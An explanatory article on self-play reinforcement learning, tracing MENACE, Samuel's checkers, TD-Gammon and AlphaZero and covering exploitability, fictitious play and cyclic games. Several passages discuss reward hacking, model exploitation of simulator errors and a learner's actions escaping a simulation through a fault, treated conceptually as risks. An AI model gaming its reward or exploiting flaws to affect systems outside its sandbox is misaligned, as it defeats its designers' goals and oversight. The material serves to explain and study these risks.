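# Self-play training and the risk of runaway optimisation in simulated environments

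## What is self-play, and what is a simulated environment?

Self-play is a way of training a computer program by having it play with or against current or older copies of itself. As the program improves, so do its opponents, and it can keep improving without a human teacher or records of human games. Self-play helped programs beat the strongest human players of Go and poker, and engineers now also apply it to robots and language models.

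Nearly all of this training takes place in a simulated environment, a program that takes the learner's action and computes what happens next. Simulation makes practice very fast and inexpensive, but nobody watches most of it. The learner also gets good at the simulation, which may differ slightly from what its designers cared about. "Runaway optimisation" is a loose name for what could go wrong as a result.

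### Learning from reward

Self-play belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on game-playing programs, introduces the parts of reinforcement learning using noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). A state is a position on the board, and an action is a move. The environment returns a reward, usually +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw or for any move that does not end the game. A policy is the player's rule for choosing an action in each state, either by specifying one move or by giving each move a probability. A value function estimates how much reward will follow from a given state if the player keeps following its policy.

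Value functions matter because the reward comes so late. A player who loses gets a single −1 at the end and no hint about which move was the mistake. One standard remedy, temporal-difference learning, nudges the estimate for each state towards the estimate for the state that came after it:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the current state, s′ is the next state, and r is the reward received between them. The learning rate α sets how much each update changes the estimate, and γ discounts later rewards; in most board games it is 1. Suppose the program estimates a position's value at 0.2, then moves to a position it estimates at 0.8. With α = 0.1, γ = 1 and no reward yet, the first estimate rises to 0.26. Over thousands of games, the final results spread back through the estimates towards the opening. Because the estimates are based on other estimates, errors can spread back in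 the same way.

The learner also has to explore. If it always plays the move it currently rates highest, it never corrects its underestimates of other moves. A common fix is to play a random move a fixed fraction of the time, say one move in ten.

None of this needs a computer. *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (Michie, 1963) describes MENACE, a noughts-and-crosses player made of matchboxes. It had one box for each of the 287 essentially different positions that the opening player can meet, and each box held coloured beads, one colour for each possible move. To choose a move, the operator shook the box for the current position, tilted it, and read the colour of the bead that rolled to the front first. After a loss, the operator removed the chosen bead from every box used in that game. After a draw, the operator added one extra bead of the chosen colour to each of those boxes,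 and after a win, three.

In the terms above, the box is the state, the bead is the action and the mix of beads is the policy. MENACE had no value function. Because reward came only at the end of a game, Michie put four beads of each colour in the box for the opening move, falling to one in the boxes for the last. Adding or removing a bead therefore changed the policy most for late moves, which Michie reasoned were probably more responsible for the result.

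### Playing against copies

In a two-player game, the opponent is part of the learner's environment, because the learner makes a move and next sees the board after the opponent has replied. In self-play, as Plaat explains it, the learner's own algorithm takes the opponent's place.

By that standard, Michie's matchbox machine MENACE did not use self-play, because it learned against a human. His later simulation on a Pegasus 2 computer did, playing both sides at about a game a second. When he let both sides learn, they reached near-expert play after a few hundred games.

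Arthur Samuel had used self-play earlier, in a checkers program described in the *IBM Journal* in July 1959. The program looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a weighted sum of 16 features, drawn from a list of 38, which was in effect a value function. His first attempts to have one learner generalise from both sides of the game went badly, so he split the program into two players. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta received its weights. Alpha got a black mark for each game it lost, and after three of these the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to get it unstuck.

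In its first series of 28 games, Alpha won 16 and lost 12. Fairly good amateurs who tried the program during games 15 to 21 called it "tricky but beatable", and by the end of the series it was considered a better-than-average player. It still could not win with two kings against one king in a double corner. Samuel thought the series was too short to show that the learning was stable.

*Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning* (DiGiovanni and Zell, 2021) defines self-play as running an algorithm against copies of itself. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) also includes past versions. The wider definition is more useful here because many systems train against a pool of their past versions.

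Self-play differs from imitation, in which a program learns to predict the moves that good human players made. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go professional Lee Sedol in 2016, combined the two. It first learned from 160,000 expert games and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used self-play alone. Imitation gives a quick start, but it needs records of human games, and a program that only imitates has no obvious way to become better than the players it copies.

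A learner that trains against a fixed opponent can also run out of things to learn. *Search Self-play* (2025) trained language models in two roles, a proposer that sets search tasks and a solver that attempts them. When the proposer was frozen, the solver's reward soon levelled off near 0.9 because it had mastered the available tasks. Training both roles together gave the highest average score. Similarly, in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), which studied a card game, a learner that faced its own current policy did better than one that faced only a hand-written strategy called Smart. It also did better than a learner that practised against its own saved past versions, by about three percentage points at most. However, the training runs were short, and according to the paper, the more varied opponents might help more over longer runs.

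### How to tell whether a player is any good

If all of a program's opponents are copies of itself, a rising win rate shows only that it beats those copies. Game theory offers a stricter test, which works best in zero-sum games, where one side's gain equals the other's loss, as in chess, Go or two-player poker.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that two-player zero-sum games have a solution of this kind. If player 1 picks the strategy whose worst case is best, and player 2 does the same, the two calculations arrive at a single number:

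max over π₁ of min over π₂ of v₁(π₁, π₂) = min over π₂ of max over π₁ of v₁(π₁, π₂)

That number is the value of the game. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) explains that an equilibrium strategy achieves at least this value on average against any opponent. Such a strategy is therefore a sensible target for self-play.

The guarantee does not carry over to games that are not zero-sum. DiGiovanni and Zell use the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but one who hunts stag alone gets nothing. If both hunt rabbit, neither gains by switching alone, so this is also an equilibrium, but they get only a fraction of what they could have had. Copies that learn to cooperate can still settle on hunting rabbit.

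Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of the zero-sum guarantee. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) defines it for a single player's strategy as the amount the best possible opponent could win against it, minus what that opponent would get at equilibrium. For example, suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1 point, a loss −1 and a tie 0, so that the value of the game is 0, and a player chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%.

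| Opponent always plays | Opponent wins | Opponent loses | Opponent's average gain per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 20% | 30% | −0.1 |
| Paper | 50% | 20% | +0.3 |
| Scissors | 30% | 50% | −0.2 |

Paper is the best reply, and mixing in the other two would only dilute it. The player's exploitability is therefore 0.3 points a round. Playing each move a third of the time brings it down to zero, which is the equilibrium. (Some papers average over the two seats instead, among them *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026). On that convention, this player paired with an equilibrium player would score 0.15, so figures from different papers need a second look before anyone compares them.)

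The same player gains an average of 0.2 a round against someone who always plays scissors. A player can do well against one set of opponents and still have a large weakness that none of them happened to find.

Anyone can check every possible reply to a strategy in rock-paper-scissors, but nobody can do this in Go. Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that finding a best response is hard in general, and that researchers fall back on training a second program to search for one. This program can show that a strategy has a weakness, but failing to find one doesn't prove that there is none.

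### Three kinds of simulated environment

Simulations differ in how closely they match what they simulate. A program that correctly implements the rules of Go simulates the game exactly, because the rules fully define the game. Given a position and a move, it returns the same position that would result on a wooden board.

A physics engine, the kind of program used to train robots, is an approximate simulator. It moves simulated bodies in small time steps and calculates collisions, friction and motor forces from simplified formulas. People have to measure or guess many of the numbers in those formulas. A robot's foot may slip on a real floor at an angle where the simulated foot holds, and a learner trained only in the simulation has had no chance to learn this.

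In the third case, a model learns the dynamics from recorded experience. This world model, usually a neural network, predicts what follows from each action. It can cover situations for which no one has good equations. It can also save a great deal of real practice, though Plaat notes that its predictions must be good and that accurate models can be difficult to build. World models tend to be least reliable where there was little recorded experience, and a learner searching for new ways to score may well end up there. This can lead to what researchers call model exploitation, which is success in a simulator or world model that depends on its errors and does not hold in the real environment.

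### What a learner can overfit to

An agent overfits when it learns patterns in its training that do not hold elsewhere. In self-play, these patterns can come from the opponents, the simulated dynamics or the scoring rule.

Even an exact simulator does not prevent problems caused by the opponents an agent trains against. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes overfitting to a single opponent, and forgetting how to beat past versions, as a well-known problem of self-play. In noughts and crosses, Michie observed that learning against an expert or otherwise stereotyped player is far quicker than learning against a random one, because the learner has to explore only a small part of the game. This probably explains the problem, since a new opponent may steer play into the part left unexplored. Samuel's program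 had a related problem, in that bad play by its opponent frequently caused it to change weights that had been right.

Overfitting to the dynamics means relying on something true only in the simulation, such as a foot that never slips. This cannot happen in Go if the program implements the rules correctly, but it is always a risk with a physics engine or a world model.

The third source is the scoring rule, a problem Samuel also saw early. He fixed one term of his scoring formula by hand, the term that rewards having more pieces than the opponent. He wrote that reversing its sign would make the program play "give-away" checkers, and that learning would only make it better at giving its pieces away. In a footnote he raised a subtler case. The program adjusted its formula to make its score for the current position agree with its score several moves later, so it could have reached perfect agreement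 by counting the squares on the board, whose number never changes. The fixed term prevented this. This kind of failure is now called reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward as written while failing at what its designers wanted. Neither better opponents nor a more accurate simulation would have fixed either fault.

### Three senses of "runaway"

Runaway optimisation is, broadly, training that moves beyond the conditions its designers checked, without a human step in the loop. The term covers three different worries, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another.

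One worry is that capability may rise faster than anyone checks it. Samuel reported that a program could learn to play better checkers than the person who wrote it in 8 or 10 hours of machine time. According to Plaat, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. No team of people could have reviewed them all. This worry applies even when the score rewards exactly what the designers want, because they may still not know how capable the program is until they test it.

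Runaway optimisation can also mean that the score or the model has a flaw, and more training pushes the learner further in the wrong direction. Give-away checkers is the purest example, since the program gets worse by its author's measure whenever it improves by its own. This can happen slowly, even to a program that is not very capable.

The last is about reach, meaning behaviour learned in simulation that has effects outside it. However strong a Go program becomes, it still only places stones on a board. Training can matter beyond the simulation only if there is a channel out of it. Engineers may open one on purpose, by loading a policy onto a drone or giving a language model access to working software. They may also leave one open by accident, if a fault in the simulation program lets the learner's actions affect the computer it runs on.

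## How does playing against itself make a program better?

After Samuel's checkers program, researchers largely gave up on self-play. Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, recall that self-taught programs usually developed eccentric, brittle strategies that looked clever but did badly against experts. Backgammon was the exception, and because two groups got self-play to work there with very different learning rules, it is a good case for studying what self-play itself contributes.

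### TD-Gammon

In backgammon, two players race their checkers around a board in opposite directions, rolling two dice to determine their moves. A player who lands on a lone enemy checker sends it back to the start. There are 21 possible rolls and about 20 legal ways to play each, so a program that looks ahead must consider several hundred continuations per turn, compared with 30 to 40 in chess. Computers in the early 1990s could not search that many continuations deeply, so a backgammon program had to rely on judging positions well.

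Gerald Tesauro of IBM had already trained one neural network, Neurogammon, on the games of human backgammon experts. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes how its successor, TD-Gammon, learned by playing against itself. TD-Gammon's network takes a board position as input and outputs four numbers that estimate how the game will end: one for each side winning normally and one for each side winning a "gammon", which counts double. To choose a move for either side, the program runs this network on every position it could legally reach and picks the best one for that side. The network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, start out random, so its first games are random too. These games can last several thousand moves, compared with 50 to 60 when people play.

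After every move, the program changes the weights by a rule called TD(λ):

wₜ₊₁ − wₜ = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) Σₖ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇w Yₖ, summing over k from 1 to t

- wₜ is the set of weights at move t, so the left side is the change in the weights.
- α is again the learning rate.
- Yₜ is the network's estimate at move t, and Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ is how much that estimate shifted one move later.
- ∇w Yₖ is a gradient. For each weight, it gives how fast the estimate for position k would rise if that weight rose slightly.
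- λ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the correction fades for earlier positions. With λ = 0.7, the current position gets the full correction, the one before it gets 0.7 of it, and the one three moves back gets about 0.34.

This is the temporal-difference update from noughts and crosses, adapted to a network. Each update changes weights that all positions share, instead of a single position's entry in a table, and λ lets one change in the estimate correct the estimates for many earlier positions. During the game, the updates only bring the network's estimates closer to its own later ones. At the end, the program replaces the difference between two estimates with z − Y, the true result minus the last estimate.

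In his first experiments, Tesauro gave the network the number of checkers at each location and no hints about good play. Within a few thousand games it had learned to hit enemy checkers, avoid exposing its own, and build blocks. A linear function, which gives each feature a fixed bonus or penalty whatever else is on the board, can express all of these habits. Even that simple strategy beat typical human beginners. The network needed tens of thousands of games to learn ideas that depend on context, such as that a block can help early in the game and become a liability later. The best of these networks, with 40 hidden units (internal nodes) and 200,000 games of training, reached a strong intermediate level, about equal to Neurogammon, which had learned from experts.

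For the versions of TD-Gammon that played leading experts, Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-designed features, such as the strength of a blockade, and later a short look-ahead. Version 1.0 lost a net 13 points in 51 games against three top players, about a quarter of a point per game. Version 2.0 lost 7 points in 38 games. Version 2.1 lost by one point over 40 games to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, who pulled ahead only in the last game.

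Because backgammon involves dice, 40 games are too few to show which of two players this close is better. TD-Gammon's effect on human play is better evidence of its strength. For 30 years, experts had opened the rolls 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1 by sliding one checker forward to a risky but promising spot. TD-Gammon played out the alternatives thousands of times, and moving a back checker did better. A few top players tried this successfully in tournaments, and by 1995 the old move had nearly disappeared from tournament play.

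TD-Gammon's estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, which is too coarse for master-level decisions. Tesauro thinks it still chose good moves because the positions available on any one turn are similar, so the network misjudged them all by about the same amount and ranked them correctly.

### Which part of self-play does the work?

TD-Gammon combined a neural network, a learning rule, an opponent always exactly as strong as the learner, and a game with dice. Pollack and Blair suspected that the opponent and the dice mattered most. To test this, they replaced the learning rule with one of the crudest available.

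The network had 3,980 weights, all initially set to zero. The program made a copy with small random changes and played the copy against the original, in pairs of games with the same dice rolls. If the copy won at least three games out of four, the program moved the original's weights 5% of the way towards the copy's. Later in the run, the copy had to win five out of six, then seven out of eight. This is hill-climbing, which means taking a small random step and keeping some of it if it seems to go up. The method used no gradients and did not try to predict results.

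After 100,000 rounds, the network won 40% of its games against PUBEVAL, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on human experts' preferences. But when Pollack and Blair repeated the run ten times with the same schedule for making the test harder, only one network was competitive. All ten were competitive when they instead made the test harder only after challengers had started succeeding often enough.

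A further experiment kept the crude learning rule and varied the opponent. The current network and its altered copy each played a third player with the same dice, and the weights changed only if the current network lost every game and the copy won every game. Against a weak fixed opponent, learning was fast, then levelled off as the network began to win most of its games. Against a strong one, learning was very slow at first and sped up as the win rate approached 50%. The best results came when the current network was the third player.

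Suppose the current network and the copy each play one game against the third player and each wins with probability p. Treat the games as independent, although the shared dice mean they weren't quite. The program learns only if the current network loses and the copy wins, which happens with probability p(1 − p). That is 25% at p = 0.5, but less than 5% at p = 0.95 or p = 0.05. An opponent of equal strength keeps p near 0.5 however good the learner gets. Self-play therefore provides an automatic curriculum, in which the problems get harder at the same pace as the learner improves, without anyone having to arrange them in order.

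Pollack and Blair concluded that TD-Gammon's learning rule was not essential to its success. Tesauro (1998), in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, objected that they had not matched his results. He ran his 1992 networks through the same test against PUBEVAL. The one with as many hidden units as Pollack and Blair's network won nearly 56%, and a larger one won 60%. He estimated that the gap between 56% and their 40–45% was 400 to 550 rating points, about the difference between an average player and a world-class one.

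Tesauro also suspected the cause was that hill-climbing had taught the network only the simple bonuses and penalties, and none of the ideas that depend on context. PUBEVAL scores positions with linear functions, so a network that had learned anything more complex ought to beat it. When he repeated the hill-climbing experiment, his best score against it was 41%. The weights were still tiny when progress stopped, and a network with such small weights behaves like a linear function.

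Tesauro's networks and the hill-climbers both trained against themselves, so the gap between them mostly reflects the learning rule. The experiment with fixed opponents kept the learning rule constant, so the gap it found reflects the opponent. An equal opponent was enough for even a very crude learner to improve, and a better learning rule led to much greater improvement.

Both sides agreed that the dice push the games into varied positions, whether or not the players would choose them. Tesauro warned that without dice, two copies of a program might visit only a narrow range of positions and settle on a "horrible strategy that nevertheless gives self-consistent results". Dice also help ensure that random games eventually end, giving the program a result to learn from.

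Pollack and Blair replayed positions from their network's backgammon games and found that, as long as the two sides' checkers could still collide, each side's chance of winning typically stayed between about 15% and 85%. Almost any move could therefore still affect the result. They also thought that backgammon made it hard for two copies to avoid exposing each other's weaknesses, because it has no draws. In chess or noughts and crosses, a learner can keep its weaknesses from being corrected by steering for draws, and a copy of equal strength may never force it to stop.

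### The AlphaGo Zero loop

Go and chess have no dice, and Tesauro doubted that the simple linear start that helped in backgammon would help much in these games, because a piece's value depends heavily on the pieces around it. AlphaGo Zero got around both problems by adding a deep network, deliberate randomness and, above all, search. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) then applied nearly the same method, under the name AlphaZero, to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go.

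The network takes a position s and outputs a probability for each move, written p, and an estimate of the result, written v. In AlphaZero, v runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Training then repeats these steps:

1. **Search.** From the current position, the program runs a fixed number of simulations, 1,600 per move in AlphaGo Zero and 800 in AlphaZero's training. Each simulation follows a path of moves through a tree of positions until it reaches one that is new to the tree. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the value to a running average for every move on the path. If the path reaches the end of the game, the rules supply the score instead.
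2. **Move.** The program picks a move with probability proportional to the number of simulations that tried it, then searches again for the other side.
3. **Score.** When the game ends, the rules give the result z, which is +1, 0 or −1.
4. **Store.** Each position goes into memory as what *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls a training triple: the position, the share of simulations that went to each move (written π), and the final result z.
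5. **Train.** The program adjusts the network so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z.
6. **Repeat** with the updated network.

The search method is called Monte Carlo tree search, after the random games that older programs played to evaluate a position. Plaat points out that the name no longer fits, because AlphaGo Zero plays no random games and relies on the network's estimate instead.

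### Choosing which move to examine

A search with only 800 simulations can't look at everything, so it needs a rule for where to spend them. *MiniZero* (2023), a comparison of programs in this family, gives the rule as follows. At each position, the simulation takes the move a with the highest score:

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average value found so far after move a. P(s,a) is the network's probability for the move, also called the prior. N(s,a) is the number of simulations that have tried the move, and the sum under the square root is the total number of visits to all moves from that position. The constant c sets the weight given to exploration. The second term is a bonus for moves with a high prior and few visits, and it shrinks as a move is visited more.

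Take a position with three legal moves, 16 visits so far and c = 1. The square root of 16 is 4.

| Move | Prior | Visits | Average value | Exploration bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.5 × 4 / 11 ≈ 0.18 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.3 × 4 / 6 = 0.20 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.2 × 4 / 2 = 0.40 | 0.45 |

The next simulation tries C, although C has the lowest prior and average value, because one visit is little evidence of its value. Suppose the simulation returns −0.35. C's average falls to −0.15, its bonus shrinks to about 0.27, and its score drops to 0.12. B now has the highest score, about 0.41, so the search tries B next. If the simulation had returned +0.45 instead, C's average would have risen to 0.25, and the search would have tried C again.

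### From visit counts to training target

The network is then trained to match π, the share of visits each move received. If the search stopped at the counts in the table, π would be 10/16, 5/16 and 1/16, or about 0.63, 0.31 and 0.06. That still favours A, mainly because the network initially favoured A. With more simulations, the average values outweigh this initial preference. If the three averages stayed at 0.10, 0.20 and 0.05 for 800 simulations, the formula would give A about 125 visits, B about 640 and C about 35. The target would then be roughly 0.16, 0.80 and 0.04, and training would push the network away from A and towards B.

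Silver and colleagues combine both parts of the training in one loss, a number that training tries to make as small as possible:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong prediction of the result. If the network estimated v = 0.1 and the player lost, the term is (−1 − 0.1)² = 1.21. The middle term, the cross-entropy, is smallest when the network's probabilities match those from the search. For the 800-simulation target above, it is about 1.14 with the old priors and would fall to 0.60 if the network matched the target exactly. The last term penalises large weights θ, which helps to prevent overfitting. Its constant c is separate from the one in the search.

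The loop works because the search plays better than the network alone. According to Plaat, the search added about 2,000 Elo points to AlphaGo Zero's rating. Elo is the rating scale used in chess, and under its usual formula, a player rated 2,000 points below an opponent is expected to score about one point in 100,000 games. Training teaches the network to approximate, without searching, the result that the search needed 1,600 simulations to find. The next search starts from this better first guess and looks further ahead, which gives the network an even better target to learn from.

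The network's estimates contain errors, which the search could have magnified. Conventional chess programs assume best play by both sides and pass the single best line's score back to the current position, so one badly overrated position can decide the move. AlphaZero's search instead averages over many positions, and Silver and colleagues argue that this tends to cancel out the errors.

In place of dice, the program adds random noise to the priors at the start of each search, so that the search may try even moves that the network rates as unlikely. During training it also chooses each move at random, in proportion to how often the search visited it, while in match play it takes the most visited move.

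AlphaGo Zero had one more safeguard. After each round of training, the new network played the best one so far, and it took over generating training data only if it won 55% of the time. As Zhang and colleagues note, AlphaZero dropped this test and always used the latest network. It still became stronger than the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, so the test was not essential, at least for these games.

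### How strong, and how fast

Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, report that after three days of training the program won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. After 40 days, it also outperformed AlphaGo Master, which had beaten Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player.

AlphaZero's first results came from 100-game matches against Stockfish and Elmo, champion programs in chess and shogi, and against the three-day AlphaGo Zero:

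| Game | Training games | Training time | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 60 | – | 40 |

In those matches every program had exactly one minute per move. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports a fuller test, with three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also won matches against a newer version of Stockfish and a version with a strong opening book. It won 91.2% of its shogi games against Elmo and 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero. The Go training in this account took 13 days rather than 34 hours.

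These opponents had not trained alongside AlphaZero, and two of them worked in a completely different way, so the results show more than a program beating its own copies. AlphaZero also independently found the dozen chess openings that people play most often.

The training times were short partly because the program used so much hardware. For each game it learned, 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generated self-play games while 64 newer ones trained the network. In chess, they generated more than 1,300 games a second. Nine hours on 5,000 chips is equivalent to about five years on one. People disagree about what such speed implies for AI in general, but it depended on thousands of chips working in parallel.

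Plaat credits the automatic curriculum for much of the gain over the original AlphaGo, which took months to train, while AlphaGo Zero took days. The curriculum probably helped, but this comparison can't show how much, because AlphaGo Zero also merged two networks into one, dropped the random games from its search and trained the merged network on the search's output. Pollack and Blair's experiment tests the curriculum more cleanly, though on a much smaller program. The self-play loop also needs tuning after it is written. Plaat notes that other groups have found AlphaGo Zero's results hard to reproduce and have spent much of their time adjusting its many settings.

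### What the loop takes for granted

The method depends on a clear result. Every estimate in the network eventually traces back to z, the result of the game, which the rules of these games determine unambiguously. There is no comparable rule for whether an essay is good or a negotiation went well. If a program has to estimate the result as well, its errors become part of the training target.

Simulation also has to be fast. Two people playing one game of chess an hour, day and night, would need about 5,000 years to play 44 million games. Tesauro noted in 1995 that games have a special advantage here. A program can generate as much experience as it needs without a real board, whereas someone training a program to trade shares may have only a fixed set of past prices.

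Finally, the program needs exact rules. AlphaZero started without human games or strategic advice, but it was given the full rules and used them in every simulation to work out which position follows a move, whether the game is over and who has won. (MuZero, a later DeepMind program, learned a model to use in its search instead.) AlphaZero's designers also made a few choices, such as stopping chess and shogi games that ran past a maximum length and scoring them as draws, so in training a win that took too long counted only as a draw. Self-play can't reveal whether such a choice is a bad one, because the same code generates and scores the games. If someone had entered a rule of chess wrongly, AlphaZero would have learned to play very well under the wrong rule.

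## Does beating earlier versions of oneself always mean progress?

A program can beat its previous version every time and still end up back where it started. Suppose a learner begins by always playing rock in rock-paper-scissors, and each new version learns the best reply to the one before. Version 2 plays paper, version 3 plays scissors, and version 4 plays rock again. The learner has returned to its original strategy after three updates, even though each new version wins every round against its predecessor. Every version is also as exploitable as a player can be, because the right opponent beats it every round.

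### The average can be better than any version

After 300 versions, 100 have played rock, 100 paper and 100 scissors. Someone who picked one of these versions at random before each round would play each move a third of the time, which is the equilibrium strategy. The learner's average play therefore approaches the equilibrium, although no single version gets any closer to it.

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the learner's average play matches the equilibrium partly by luck, because the game is so symmetrical. If a win with rock instead earns 2 points and the loser loses 2, players at equilibrium choose rock a quarter of the time, paper half the time and scissors a quarter. But the best reply to each move is the same as before, so the learner goes round the same cycle and still plays each move a third of the time on average. Against this mix, an opponent who always plays rock wins 2 points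 a third of the time and loses 1 point a third of the time, for an average gain of a third of a point per round.

Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, fixes this by replying to the whole record of past play instead of the latest version. In the ordinary game, with ties going to the move the learner did not just play, it runs like this:

| Rounds so far | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Next move |
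|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Paper |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Paper |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Scissors |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Rock |
| 9 | 4 | 2 | 3 | Paper |
| 99 | 34 | 32 | 33 | Paper |

The next move still cycles through rock, paper and scissors, but each one changes the average of past moves less. After 99 rounds, the best possible opponent would gain only about 0.01 points a round against that average. In the game where wins with rock count double, the same procedure approaches the correct mix of a quarter rock, half paper and a quarter scissors.

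### Low regret

Regret gives a general test of whether averaging will work. A player's average regret is how much more it would have won per round by sticking to the best single move in hindsight, if the opponent had played exactly the same moves:

average regret = max over a of (1/T) Σₜ [u(a, bₜ) − u(aₜ, bₜ)]

Here T is the number of rounds, aₜ and bₜ are the two players' moves in round t, and u is the first player's payoff. Suppose two copies of the cycling learner each reply to the other's last move. If both start with rock, they tie every round and score 0. In the ordinary game, no fixed move would have done better over a full cycle, so their regret is zero. When a win with rock counts double, always playing rock would have averaged a third of a point per round, so their regret stays at a third however long they play.

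In a two-player zero-sum game, if both players' average regrets shrink towards zero, their average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium. Suppose player 1 won g points a round on average, and neither player's average regret is above ε. Then no fixed move would have earned player 1 more than g + ε a round against player 2's average strategy. Player 2 won −g a round, so by the same reasoning no fixed move could have held player 1's average strategy below g − ε. If both play their average strategies, neither can gain more than 2ε a round by switching.

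Regret matching is a simple way to get low regret. For each move, it keeps a running total of how much better that move would have done than the player's current mix, and it plays moves in proportion to their positive totals. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who starts by mixing equally and faces paper has totals of −1 for rock, 0 for paper and +1 for scissors, so it plays scissors next. If the opponent then plays rock, the totals become 0, 2 and 1, and the player switches to two-thirds paper and one-third scissors. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) point out in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* that getting within ε of equilibrium takes at worst on the order of 1/ε² rounds, so halving the error can take four times as many rounds.

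### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee covers the average strategy, but an engineer usually ends up with the latest network. Averaging the weights of several networks is not the same as averaging their play, so using the average strategy means storing old versions or training another network to imitate them. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) proved that the latest strategies can also converge if each player is penalised for departing from a fixed reference strategy. They converge to the equilibrium of the game with the penalty included, so if the reference strategy plays rock too often, some of that bias remains.

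The guarantee of reaching equilibrium is also about the long run. The Diplomacy program DORA, which Bakhtin and colleagues trained in 2021, used an algorithm whose exact form provably reaches equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. DORA approximated the exact calculations with neural networks and scored 87% over 26 games against top human players of a two-player version of Diplomacy. But an opponent trained specifically to beat DORA won 90.5% of the time, which shows that a method that is sound in the limit can produce a superhuman player that is still very exploitable.

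If the game is not zero-sum, even the average can be wrong. For example, suppose two friends get 2 points each for meeting at café A, 1 point each for meeting at café B, and nothing if they miss each other. They always go together, alternating between A and B. Neither has any regret, since always going to A would have meant missing their friend half the time. But averaging their strategies replaces this coordination with separate coin flips, and either friend could then do better by always going to A.

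Having more than two players causes trouble even when the game is zero-sum, because two of them can cooperate at the expense of a third. DiGiovanni and Zell note that fictitious play need not converge in games that are not zero-sum. They also consider the usual definition of regret too weak for self-play, where one could design the copies to cooperate. A method can still work without a guarantee, as regret-based self-play did when it produced superhuman play in six-player poker.

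### Splitting a game into skill and cycles

How much a self-play learner goes in circles depends on the game. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, write φ(v, w) for the advantage of player v over player w, for example v's chance of winning minus one half. They call a game transitive if every player has a rating f and the advantage is just the difference in ratings:

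φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

In a cyclic game, each player's advantages over some opponents are cancelled out by its disadvantages against others, so its average advantage is zero. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), which applies this split to aligning language models, calculates a player's rating as its average advantage over all the players. The cyclic part is what remains after subtracting the differences between players' ratings.

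Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. The ratings are then 0.1 for A, 0 for B and −0.1 for C.

| Match | Advantage | Difference in ratings | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| B against C | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| C against A | +0.1 | −0.2 | +0.3 |

A is the best of the three on average, and the last column shows a rock-paper-scissors cycle. A learner that moved from C to B to A would improve by this measure. If it then moved back to C, it would again win most of its games against its previous version, but it would lose all of that improvement. The split between average strength and the cycle also depends on which opponents are considered possible. If nobody ever played like C, the cycle would disappear.

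Self-play relies on the assumption that a player who beats the latest version would also beat all the earlier ones, which is guaranteed only if the cyclic part of the game is small enough. When the assumption holds, self-play works very well. In the Elo rating model, the effect of a small improvement on the chance p of winning is proportional to p(1 − p). This quantity is largest when the players are equal, which is also why an equal opponent was the best teacher in Pollack and Blair's backgammon experiment.

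### Real games are most cyclic in the middle

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, suggest that the games people enjoy can be pictured as a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents how much cycling there is among players of that skill. The shape is narrow at the top because the strongest players leave few weaknesses for a particular style to exploit, and narrow at the bottom because there are few ways to lose to everybody. It is wider in the middle, where many styles of play beat some rivals and lose to others.

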